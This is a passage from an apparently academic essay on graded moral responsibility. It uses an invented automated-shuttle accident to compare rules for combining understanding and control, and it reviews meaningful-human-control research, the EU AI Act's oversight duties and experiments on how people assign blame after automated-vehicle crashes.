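where the second term counts as 0 if it would be negative. The assassin who turns on the second switch has degree 0.4. The assassin who shoots a doomed man has degree α, and so does the manager with the eager director. Beckers says that α expresses the relative importance of the two terms, but he does not suggest a value. If α is 0.05, the manager is hardly responsible at all. If it is 1, the manager is as responsible as someone who made certain of a harm that would not otherwise have happened but had no chance of being its cause, if there could be such a person.

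Beckers's proposal has the form of a hybrid reading, but its minimum is close to zero, because any increase in probability is enough to pass the test if the person also caused the outcome.

### Simple rules for the shuttle case

A more direct approach is to score each person's understanding and control separately, then combine the scores. The scores below are invented. The supervisor gets a low score for control because they had only a small chance of stopping the shuttle in time.

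| | Engineer | Manager | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Control | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Threshold: at least 0.5 on both | not responsible | not responsible | not responsible |
| Product of the two scores | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Hybrid: product, with at least 0.25 on both | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0 |

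With the threshold at 0.5, nobody is responsible, because the engineer has too little control, the manager too little understanding, and the supervisor too little of both. Multiplying the two scores, or taking the lower one, gives the manager slightly more blame than the engineer, while averaging them gives both the same. The hybrid differs from simple multiplication only for the supervisor, whose understanding is below the minimum. Each score applies to one person, and whether we can add the scores together is a separate question about responsibility gaps.

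Now suppose the manager had skimmed the report's first page, raising their understanding from 0.4 to 0.5. Under the threshold rule, the manager goes from no responsibility to full responsibility. The product rises from 0.32 to 0.40, the lower score from 0.4 to 0.5, and the average from 0.6 to 0.65. If one page makes only a small difference to what someone understands, these smaller changes seem more reasonable than the threshold rule's jump.

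The hybrid has a jump too, but a much smaller one. If the supervisor's understanding rose from just below 0.25 to exactly 0.25, the supervisor's responsibility would go from 0 to 0.075. We could remove this jump too by measuring each score from the minimum, so that 0.25 counts as 0 and 1 still counts as 1. Multiplying the adjusted scores gives about 0.06 for the engineer and 0.15 for the manager. The engineer, who was nearly level with the manager before, now has less than half the manager's responsibility because the engineer's control is only just above the minimum. The way we build in a minimum can therefore matter more than whether we have one.

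### What could justify one rule over another?

The average is the easiest rule to reject. Suppose a researcher on another continent knew everything about the shuttle but had no means of affecting it. The researcher would score 1 for understanding and 0 for control, for an average of 0.5, twice the supervisor's. John, who innocently takes the treadmill button for a light switch, would also get about 0.5, because he had full control over pressing it. Giving the scores different weights would not help, since a high score on one would still make up for a 0 on the other. If control and understanding are both necessary for responsibility, the rule must give 0 when either is 0, as the product and the lower score do.

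There is a good argument for multiplying the scores if we interpret them as probabilities. Understanding is then the chance that a person would recognise the danger, and control is the chance that they would prevent the accident once they had recognised it. The product is the chance that the person would have prevented the accident, which is close to Brink and Nelkin's idea of a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. But a manager who never reads reports is unlikely to recognise any danger, and should not get a low score for that reason. It would be fairer to use the chance that a reasonably careful person in the manager's position would have recognised it. Since the report was available, this might be 0.9 instead of 0.4, and the manager's product would be 0.72. The case for holding the manager far more responsible than the engineer therefore depends less on the rule for combining the scores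 than on whether understanding includes what a person could easily have learned.

A person's lower score is the highest threshold that the person would meet. If we move the threshold down from 0.5 to 0.4, the manager becomes responsible. At 0.3 the engineer does too, and at 0.2 so does the supervisor. Someone who believes in a threshold but has no idea where between 0 and 1 it lies could therefore treat the lower score as the chance that a person is responsible. On this interpretation, the manager's score of 0.4 means that we are 40 per cent confident that the manager is responsible, not that the manager is partly responsible. People who talk about partial responsibility may sometimes be expressing this kind of uncertainty.

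The lower score is less convincing as a measure of responsibility itself. Suppose a colleague of the engineer had the same control, 0.3, but understood the danger only to degree 0.3. Taking the lower score gives both of them 0.3, although the engineer knew far more about what could happen. Multiplying the scores gives the engineer 0.27 and the colleague 0.09. The lower score would be right only if understanding beyond what a person can act on made no difference. That seems wrong here, because better figures would have given the engineer a stronger reason to use what little influence they had.

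### Are the scores more than rankings?

All of this assumes that the ratios between the scores are meaningful, not just their order. We can be fairly sure that the engineer understood more of the danger than the manager, and the manager more than the supervisor. But it is far from clear that the engineer understood exactly four and a half times as much as the supervisor, as scores of 0.9 and 0.2 imply.

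If only the order of the understanding scores is meaningful, we can replace them with any others that keep the same order. Their squares, for example, are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04. The products are then 0.24 for the engineer, 0.13 for the manager and 0.01 for the supervisor, so the engineer is now well ahead of the manager, although no fact about the accident has changed. The threshold verdict stays the same as long as we square the threshold too, because it depends only on the order of the scores and where the threshold falls in that order. This advantage of the threshold reading does not depend on whether responsibility is all-or-nothing.

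Whichever scores we choose, the engineer and the manager each score at least as high as the supervisor on both control and understanding, so any sensible rule will make the supervisor no more responsible than either of them. The engineer and the manager each score higher than the other on one of the two, so to compare them we need to know how much control a given amount of understanding is worth.

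The rules depend on this exchange rate to different extents. Suppose we halve everyone's understanding score, as if we had changed its units. Multiplying the scores still puts the manager slightly ahead of the engineer. Taking the lower score now puts the engineer ahead, by 0.3 to 0.2, and averaging now puts the manager ahead, by 0.5 to about 0.38. Multiplication therefore doesn't require understanding and control to share a unit, though each scale must have a true zero and meaningful ratios. The other two rules compare or add the scores directly, which makes sense only if 0.4 of understanding is as much as 0.4 of control.

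Criminal law mostly ranks states of mind instead of using such numbers, as Ashton explains. Direct intent, where the person aims at a result, ranks highest. Oblique intent, where the person knows that the result is virtually certain as a side effect, is next, followed by recklessness and negligence. Each crime requires a minimum state of mind on this scale, so a killing that is murder if the killer intended it may be only manslaughter if the killer was reckless. In the United Kingdom, recklessness requires awareness of the risk. A manager who suspected that the shuttle could not see cyclists might therefore be reckless, while one who never thought about it could at most be negligent. Lawyers can rank the first manager as more culpable without measuring the difference.

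Ranked categories are less useful for comparing the manager, who had the power to prevent the accident, with the engineer, who had the knowledge. They differ in kind as well as amount, and a ranking of mental states covers only one of the two differences. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid much of the problem because in their account understanding and control affect the same probabilities. What people know determines how likely they think the harm is, and what they can do determines which alternatives they have. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need a parameter N once they add the cost of the alternatives, and Beckers needs a parameter α once he adds the chance of being a cause. In both cases someone still has to choose a number that determines how unlike things are combined.

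### Bernstein's puzzle about causal shares

Even if we could measure understanding exactly, we would still need to know what it means to contribute more or less to an accident. Bernstein raises a puzzle about this in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*. In each of two cases, two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim, who dies. In the first case, one bullet would have been enough. In the second, the victim is unusually hardy and dies only because both bullets hit. Are the assassins in the first case more, less, or equally responsible compared with those in the second?

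The two pairs may be equally responsible because they did the same thing with the same intentions. But Bernstein thinks this separates responsibility from what people actually cause. She finds it plausible that, other things being equal, a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution to it. If so, the two pairs should differ in responsibility, but it is not clear which pair is more responsible. If causing a death means supplying what produces it, each assassin in the first case contributed more, because each supplied everything needed to kill the victim, while each in the second supplied only half. If it means making a difference, the assassins in the second case contributed more, because either could have saved the victim by not shooting, while neither assassin in the first case could have.

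Bernstein thinks both ideas of causation are legitimate and that there is no clear rule for choosing between them. Either way, luck affects how responsible people are, because the assassins cannot control how hardy their victim is. She calls this proportionality luck.

The formulas also disagree about the puzzle, so adopting one of them means taking a side on it. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is based on making a difference. In a parallel example about two children throwing rocks at a bottle, it gives each child 1/2 if one rock would have been enough and 1 if both were needed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure depends on what people believed before they acted. If each assassin expected his own bullet to kill the victim and no one else to shoot, each has the same degree in both cases.

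The same problem could arise in the shuttle company. Suppose two managers both sign the order extending the hours. If the order needs only one signature, Chockler and Halpern's rule gives each manager a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it needs both, each gets 1, because either manager could have kept the shuttle off the road by refusing to sign. Requiring both signatures therefore doubles each manager's responsibility, which may seem strange because most people would see the requirement as a way to share the decision.

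Bernstein argues that none of the leading theories of causation gives us the right degrees. On one theory, a cause transfers energy to its effect, so we could measure each person's contribution by the energy they transferred. But a scientist who hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for testing transfers far more energy to it than a politician who breaks into the controls and presses the launch button, yet the politician is more responsible for the launch. On the simplest theory of difference-making, an outcome either depends on an act or does not, so there are no degrees. Models like Chockler and Halpern's can do better because they allow more complicated comparisons. Bernstein replies that when such models fit our moral judgments, this is largely because their builders relied on those judgments in deciding what to include.

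If she is right, we cannot settle how responsible the manager is by first finding out how much the manager caused. This is clearest with failures to act. In one of Bernstein's examples, two friends, one a martial arts expert and the other untrained, watch a mugging that they could have stopped together but not separately. The mugging depends equally on each of them doing nothing, but the expert seems more responsible because the expert could have done more. The supervisor and the engineer also failed to act, and their control scores of 0.3 are estimates of what they could have done, not of how much of the accident each of them caused.

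## Can enough understanding be measured and written into rules?

Researchers on automated driving have tried to replace invented scores, such as 0.9 for the engineer's understanding and 0.4 for the manager's, with real ones. Between 2017 and 2021, philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers at Delft University of Technology worked on turning the tracking and tracing conditions into something engineers and policy-makers could assess. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) bring the results together in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. They warn that notions like responsibility will always keep a qualitative element, so we should expect any numbers to be rough.

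### Putting reasons in order

Before scoring anyone, an assessor has to know whose reasons a vehicle should respond to. To address this, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered reasons by how closely they guide what a vehicle does. A driver's intention to brake now is very close to the car's behaviour, a plan to be home by six is further away, and a society's norm that cars must not endanger cyclists is further still. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* that more distant reasons are also more complex and affect the vehicle only through closer ones. Different people typically hold each kind of reason, so the ordering includes designers and policy-makers who never operate the vehicle.

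In the shuttle case, the supervisor's intention to stop the shuttle would be closest to its behaviour, followed by the manager's plan for an evening service and then the city's concern for cyclists. This helps explain why others besides the supervisor have some control. But the ordering is part of the tracking condition and does not measure how much anyone understands. Closeness is also a poor guide to responsibility, since the manager's plan did more to endanger the cyclist than anything the supervisor intended. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that society must decide which people and reasons should count, and that nobody can standardise this decision once and for all.

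### Three crashes and a yes-or-no verdict

The same six researchers first judged tracing without scoring it. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examined three crashes in the United States. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck's trailer, and the Tesla's driver died. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision, but Uber had disabled its emergency braking and the operator was distracted. Two months later in California, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car.

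Calvert and colleagues conclude that neither the drivers nor the designers satisfied both clauses of the tracing condition, so there was a gap in control. They think the drivers could be expected to realise that others might hold them responsible. But they doubt that the drivers properly appreciated what the cars could do, or how slowly they themselves would react after a long spell of just watching. The designers knew that their cars could not cope with every situation, but their companies' disclaimers suggested that they had only a "limited recognition" of themselves as morally responsible.

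This is a threshold reading in practice. The summary table records the designers' limited recognition of their responsibility as a plain "no", as if they had none. The evidence for the verdict is also rather weak. Calvert and colleagues do not know how well the drivers had been trained. They rely partly on research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation, which is good evidence about drivers in general. They also rely on the three drivers' failure to react in time, but a driver who understands a car very well can still miss an emergency. And a company's lawyers may write a disclaimer regardless of how its engineers feel about their own responsibility.

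### From a verdict to a score

Santoni de Sio and colleagues also describe a scoring method, which they call an evaluation cascade. It covers four aspects of a vehicle and the people connected with it:

- A: the exercise of operational control over the vehicle
- B: the involvement of a human
- C: the person's ability to understand and use the system
- D: the person's ability to understand their own moral responsibility for it

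C and D correspond to clauses (a) and (b) of the tracing condition. An assessor scores each person who might be in control on each aspect, using a six-point scale like those psychologists use to ask people how much of something they perceive. Santoni de Sio and colleagues expect the assessors to be mainly policy-makers and engineers. The scores are the assessors' judgments, so drivers and designers don't have to take a test.

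The assessor takes the highest score that anybody achieved on each aspect, then works down the list, never letting an aspect score higher than the one before it. The final result is therefore the lowest of the four best scores:

tracing score = min(best A, best B, best C, best D)

The worked example is a vehicle that a person can either drive or leave to drive itself. It scores 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, but only 2 for each kind of understanding, so its final score is 2 out of 5. It was fairly easy to establish who or what was operating the car, but much harder to find a person who understood the car and their own part in what it did.

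The best scores can come from different people, which causes a problem. Suppose an assessor gives the people in the shuttle case these scores, with a low D for the engineer, who did not expect to answer for accidents at dusk:

| | Engineer | Manager | Supervisor | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: understanding of the shuttle | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D: understanding of own responsibility | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
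| Lower of C and D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If A and B are also at least 4, the shuttle scores 4 out of 5 on the cascade, yet nobody involved both understands the shuttle well and expects to answer for it. The weapon whose programmers know its limits and whose commanders accept responsibility could score 5 out of 5, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used it to illustrate a responsibility gap.

This looks like a flaw in the method rather than a change in the theory, because Santoni de Sio and colleagues still say that at least one person must have both the technical expertise and the moral awareness. An easy fix is for the assessor to take each person's lower score and then use the highest of these, which gives 2 for the shuttle.

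Even then, because the method takes the lower score, it treats a 2 for understanding the machine and a 2 for understanding one's responsibility as equally serious.

### Does a low score mean little control or none?

The cascade treats control as a matter of degree, since a score of 2 out of 5 seems to mean a little control. A score of 0 on any aspect makes the total 0, so the method has a minimum, but a very low one. Santoni de Sio and colleagues write that meaningful human control "is not binary", and that people's suitability to bear responsibility depends on how fully they meet the conditions. They do not say how much control a person needs to be responsible, or how much responsibility then follows. They think this depends on further philosophical, cultural and social considerations.

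The verdict on the three crashes was "no", although those cars also shared the driving between a person and a machine. The two methods are consistent if the pass mark is above 2, but the researchers never set one. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, come closer to a graded reading of responsibility itself. They write that if a driver or a pedestrian has no fair opportunity to meet their obligations, this implies "a diminished responsibility and blameworthiness" after an accident, but they do not say that it removes responsibility altogether.

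Calvert and Mecacci have also tried to express the two conditions in equations. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, they applied the equations to an automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist safely while still arriving on time. They had to make assumptions about, for example, how drivers learn and how moral responsibility influences what the system does. They left some things without an equation, such as how a society's values affect the risks it will accept. The equations may help designers compare versions of a car, but it would be unwise to use them to decide how much anyone is to blame.

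### Counting what a driver has to know

Another approach is to work out what understanding a job requires. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, start with a driver who has just passed a European driving test. They use testing standards and an international convention on road traffic to count 128 skills, such as steering, and 254 rules. They add 65 kinds of "knowledge-based behaviour", which drivers need in unfamiliar situations, such as a skid. They find no agreed list of these behaviours, so they compile one from descriptions of advanced driving courses.

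They then estimate how the numbers change as cars take over more of the driving. When a car controls its own steering and speed under the driver's supervision, the driver needs only 114 of the skills and 250 of the rules, but the number of knowledge-based behaviours rises to 81. People who leave the routine work to the car may therefore need to understand more than they did.

These counts could help someone design a driving course, but they are a poor measure of understanding. Each item counts as one, however dangerous it is to lack it. Knowing that a car fails to detect cyclists at dusk would add only one item to a list of 81. The counts also measure what the task demands, not whether a particular driver can do it. In the same article, Heikoop and colleagues say the tracing condition requires someone who can "fully understand the real capabilities of the system". That is much stricter than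 the 2018 wording, and even a score of 4 out of 5 would presumably not satisfy it.

Heikoop and several of the same researchers also held a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners. The examiners said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure that drivers understand the assistance systems in new cars. They did not think that driver training could prepare people to monitor an automated car, because monitoring takes a lot of practice and a temperament that not everyone has. If they are right, requiring drivers to pass a test would not make them good supervisors, however high the pass mark.

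*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) extends the approach from cars to autonomous systems in general. The assessor first maps everyone who can influence the machine, from its user and any remote supervisor to designers, trainers, regulators and society. For tracing, the assessor then follows the chain of control from each person to the machine and checks that person's ability and knowledge. Training or a licence can serve as certification. Because the framework is generic, people in each field have to work out the detailed requirements.

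Calvert's framework has two advantages for a case like the shuttle's. It covers the manager, who changed the hours, as well as the supervisor, whereas a licence for supervisors alone would miss the manager. It also allows for change, since users learn from experience and designers update their machines. A supervisor who understood the shuttle last year may not understand it after an update. Similarly, Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, calls meaningful human control a principle to guide design and "not an end-state".

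### What the EU's AI Act requires

Legislators have written a requirement much like clause (a) into law without a good measure of understanding. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "properly understand" its "relevant capacities and limitations". The provider must also enable them to monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

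Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the Act does not specify what a proper understanding is, but its requirement varies. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and providers must enable overseers to understand the system "as appropriate and proportionate". For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

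In a given context, however, a company has either done enough or not. The Act therefore sets a threshold that rises with the risk, like the one many writers favour for patients' decisions.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Even then, the articles would probably not apply directly to the shuttle, because the Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate laws on vehicle approval. Those laws require the European Commission to take requirements such as Article 14's into account when it makes new rules for AI safety components.

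If similar duties applied to the shuttle, there would be a clear breach. Nobody had enabled the supervisor to understand its limitations, since the company had said that the shuttles detect cyclists. If the company had instead offered an excellent course and the supervisor had slept through it, the company might have satisfied Article 14, which requires only that overseers be enabled to understand. It could still have breached Article 26, which requires overseers who actually have the necessary competence.

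Neither article requires overseers to understand that other people may fairly blame them, so the Act has no counterpart to clause (b). The competence requirement covers the supervisor but not the manager. But Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so if those had restricted the shuttle to daylight, the evening service would have been a breach however well the manager understood the danger.

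### Training records and test scores

A company will probably produce training records and test results to show that its overseers are competent. A training record may show only that someone enrolled or attended. Anne, the lifeguard who slipped out of her training for ten minutes to smoke, could have had a perfect training record.

A test is better evidence, but a total score doesn't show what a person fails to understand. Suppose supervisors must answer at least 16 of 20 questions correctly. One supervisor misses only the question about low light and passes with 19. Another answers that question correctly, misses five others and fails with 15. At dusk, the second may well be the safer supervisor. Examiners could make the most important questions compulsory, much as a single dangerous fault is enough to fail a British driving test. But they would have to know in advance which questions matter,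 and they couldn't write questions about undiscovered faults in the system.

The test might also be wrong. If the company based it on what it tells its staff, a supervisor would get a mark for answering that the shuttles detect cyclists, and could score 20 out of 20 without knowing about the danger. Such a test shows only that people have learned what the company taught them, so a regulator would have to check the teaching against the engineer's results.

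Understanding can also be useless to people who have no time to act on it. In a truck platoon, several trucks follow one another closely while exchanging signals, and the drivers behind the first truck must be ready to take over. Calvert and colleagues question how much control those drivers could regain. A driver might answer every question about the system correctly and still be unable to brake in time. A knowledge test would have to be combined with a performance test, preferably one given after an hour of uneventful driving.

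### Breaking a rule and deserving blame

Even a perfect test of understanding would not show where moral responsibility begins. Regulators choose a pass mark partly for reasons unrelated to blame, such as the cost of training and how easily inspectors can check compliance. If a regulator raised the pass mark from 16 to 17, a supervisor who scored 16, stayed on duty and ignored a warning would be no less responsible for the accident that followed.

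People can also deserve blame when all their paperwork is in order. A manager with every required certificate still takes a blameworthy risk by extending the shuttle's hours while suspecting that it fails to detect cyclists at dusk. A supervisor whose certificate expired the day before may understand the shuttle perfectly and do everything possible to prevent an accident. If a cyclist is injured anyway, somebody has broken a rule, but the supervisor is hardly to blame for the injuries.

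The legal rule still matters morally, because it can change what people ought to do and what they can offer as an excuse. If a regulation required managers to read the safety report before changing a shuttle's hours, the manager could not easily say that reading it was the engineers' job. A manager who knew about the regulation and ignored it, believing this was wrong, would be to blame even on Zimmerman's very demanding view. A certificate can also help excuse someone. A supervisor who passed an apparently sound test had some reason to feel competent, and so less reason to look for dangers that the training left out.

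Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to consider several factors when they set a fine, including whether the breach was intentional or negligent and the offender's "degree of responsibility" in light of the precautions it took. A threshold therefore determines whether there was a breach, but the size of the fine can vary with these factors. The fines fall mainly on organisations, so they would not settle how much blame the engineer, the manager and the supervisor each deserve.

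## Do people's judgments of blame follow degrees of control and understanding?

People who hear about an accident blame those involved without applying a set formula or threshold. Psychologists study these judgments mostly by describing a harm and asking participants to rate each person's part in it. The ratings might rise steadily with what a person knew and could do, or they might jump once that knowledge and ability reach a certain level.

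### Harm that someone could foresee

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked participants to rate how much key events in a sequence caused a bad outcome, and how much blame those events deserved. Participants gave intentional actions higher ratings for both cause and blame than unintentional actions or physical events, and gave later events higher ratings than earlier ones. In a second experiment, foreseeability also had a strong influence. Participants rated actions with highly foreseeable results higher for both blame and cause.

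The second of these effects is odd, because what a person could foresee should not change what they caused, and Kaiserman treats the two as separate dimensions of responsibility. Lagnado and Channon think their results fit best with the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory of "culpable control", on which people who want to blame someone tend to exaggerate that person's control over the harm. If so, people may rate someone's control highly because they already blame them, rather than the other way around.

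Foreseeability also seems to explain why people are more lenient about remote harms. In three experiments with 1,302 participants in total, *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* found that judgments were milder when the causal chain from action to outcome was longer or its links were weaker. Engelmann (2022), in the thesis *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, argues that people see a chain of events as a weaker connection than a direct one, and so infer that the person at the start was less able to foresee the outcome. Distance had only a small effect once the experimenters controlled for factors that earlier studies had mixed up with it, while knowledge that the causal links existed substantially affected judgments of responsibility.

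This suggests that people care about something like the epistemic condition. But comparing only two levels, such as knowing and not knowing or high and low foreseeability, cannot show whether blame rises gradually or jumps at a threshold, because either pattern could produce the same two results.

Some judgments seem to depend on neither understanding nor control. Cushman (2008) found that when someone tried and failed to cause harm, participants blamed them less if the harm then happened by independent means than if it did not happen at all. Suppose a poisoner puts too little arsenic in a drink. On this pattern, people would blame the poisoner less if the victim died of an unrelated heart attack that night than if the victim lived, although the poisoner knew and did the same things in both cases. Cushman explains such results by two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for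 whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and examine the state of mind behind it. When the victim dies of something else, people using the first process presumably find another cause and so blame the poisoner less.

### How much difference a person made

Experiments on teams show gradual changes in blame more clearly. In the second experiment in *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), 61 psychology students read about teams of four players, A, B, C and D. Each player had to click on a moving dot often enough in a fixed time, and the team won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. The students rated how much each player was to blame for a loss, from 0 to 10. The table gives their average ratings for A, who failed every time, next to Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other results that would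 have to change before A's result became decisive.

| Who succeeded | k | 1/(k + 1) | Average blame for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | 3 | 0.25 | 3.69 |
| Nobody | 2 | 0.33 | 5.75 |
| Only C | 1 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1.00 | 6.95 |

The blame ratings follow the order the formula predicts, though the difference between the two middle ratings was not statistically significant. Blame rose much less steeply than the formula's values. When B succeeded, and so had already done the job that A and B shared, the students still gave A more than half the blame they gave when A's failure was decisive. Presumably they also blamed A just for playing badly. When everyone failed, they blamed C and D more than A and B, which the formula does not predict, since k is 2 for all four.

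*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) explains that last result by adding a second factor, how important a player looks before the game starts. Forty people online rated players' responsibility from 0 to 100. When the team needed a player to succeed, that player's average rating was 48 if two other results would have had to change to make the player decisive, 58 if one would, and 82 or 90 if the player was already decisive. Among players one change away from being decisive, the average was 66 if the team could not win without the player, but only 25 if any one of three players could have done the same job.

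Many participants must have chosen an answer between no responsibility and full responsibility, because the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 34. If everyone had applied a threshold, with 48 people in 100 judging a player fully responsible and the rest judging the player not responsible at all, the average would still have been 48, but the standard deviation would have been about 50. Some of the answers in between may have expressed doubt about whether the player was responsible, rather than a belief that the player was partly responsible.

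A weighted sum of importance and decisiveness fitted their ratings best. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the count of changes alone. This gives little support to the averaging rule, which would make a well-informed but powerless researcher partly responsible for the shuttle accident. Importance and decisiveness are both closer to control than to understanding, and Lagnado and colleagues assumed a sum without testing it against a product. Zultan and colleagues deliberately left out what the players knew or intended.

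Lagnado and colleagues also describe an earlier game in which each member of a team quickly estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. In one version, the team won only if every estimate was within 2 of the right answer. Errors of 3 and 4 both lost the game, but participants gave more blame to a player who was off by 4, so their judgments still varied with the size of the error beyond the threshold.

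### The person nearest the harm

Lagnado and Channon's finding about later events has a parallel in cases where one person instructs another. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people in Britain about Adam, who tells Ben how to attack a woman and make it look like an accident. Ben attacks her and she dies. Participants rated both men's causation and blame twice, once freely and once with ratings that had to add up to 100. The researchers converted the free ratings into shares and averaged the two sets, which gave Ben 58 per cent of the causation and 54 per cent of the blame.

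Participants blamed Ben slightly more than Adam, although Adam arguably made more difference to the woman's death. Ben said he would not have attacked her without Adam's instructions, while Adam could perhaps have found somebody else or done it himself. British and American law also generally treats a person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the killer. In three further studies, participants again held the person who carried out the harm more responsible. What the two people intended affected judgments more than how close they were to the outcome, and if the instigator strongly intended the harm, participants blamed the person who carried it out less.

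Because the scores are shares of blame, they show only how participants compared the two men. A participant who thought both men were fully to blame would have given Ben half, as would one who thought both were slightly to blame.

### Drivers who could hardly have avoided a crash

When a system is automated, the person nearest the harm may have very little control. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about cases in which a car driven jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. But the human may have had less chance of avoiding the mistake, since it is hard to stay alert while a machine does the driving.

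*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people allow for this. (This is Niek Beckers, a robotics researcher at Delft, not the Beckers whose formula for responsibility includes α.) The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it meets a situation it cannot handle and signals her to take over at once. She fails to, and the car crashes.

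In one story, Robyn has been paying full attention. In the others, she has been distracted for a shorter or longer time, either by choice (looking for a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen) or unintentionally (her mind had wandered to dinner or her holidays). Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware she was, how able she was to take control, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were for the accident.

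Participants saw that distraction made the driver less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but they still held her mainly responsible in every story. In the researchers' statistical model, the car was rated about 65 points less responsible than she was, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Participants blamed her somewhat more if she was distracted, but it made no significant difference whether she had chosen the distraction. They didn't shift any blame to the manufacturer when she was less able to act.

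The effect of ability itself is the most useful figure for comparing the two readings. Each extra point of ability that participants attributed to Robyn was associated with only 0.07 points more responsibility (99 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.23). Even at the top of that range, participants would have rated a driver who seemed 50 points more able only about 12 points more responsible, rather than the 50 points expected if responsibility rose point for point with control.

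Participants may have had a good reason for this. Many said that Robyn had chosen to use the car, that the manual explained what she was expected to do, and that she had failed to supervise the car. They were in effect tracing her responsibility back to an earlier choice, as Timpe does with the drunk driver. On that view, what she could do in the last second matters less than what she agreed to beforehand. But while the drunk driver knows what alcohol does, Robyn may not know that supervising a car wears down her attention. If she doesn't, she agreed to supervise it without understanding how hard that would be. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about this effect, and they leave open whether doing so would have changed the ratings.

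There are other reasons for caution. Participants were asked how "responsible" each party was, which they could take to mean causal or legal responsibility as well as blame. Of the 250 participants, 201 had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. In the published summary of the stories, the longer daydream lasts only "a few seconds", like the shorter one. If participants read the same words, the comparison between long and short distractions is weaker than it appears.

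People do take some account of a driver's control. Beckers and colleagues cite several studies in which participants moved blame from the driver to the car or its maker if the driver had no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override the machine. Drivers who had a way to override it got about as much blame as if they had been driving themselves. Compared with Robyn's case, this looks more like a threshold than a scale. Participants seem to have considered whether the driver had a way to intervene, but not how likely it was to work. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different stories. If the pattern holds, though, people would tend to blame the shuttle's supervisor, who had a way to stop the shuttle but very little chance of using it in time.

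### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. The operator has limited control over the system but is the most visible person when something goes wrong.

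Calling somebody a moral crumple zone therefore means claiming both that they received most of the blame and that they had too little control to deserve it. Robyn's case supports the first claim, and it also supports the second if we accept that a driver's responsibility should not exceed her ability. Ben also got more blame than the person behind him, but he had full control over what he did, so a tendency to blame whoever is nearest is not enough to make someone a moral crumple zone.

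The usual real example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

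But the agency also listed failings at Uber that contributed to the crash. The company had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept changing its classification of Herzberg without identifying her as a pedestrian. Some months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its supervisors rarely checked recordings of the operators. The agency also criticised Arizona's oversight and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

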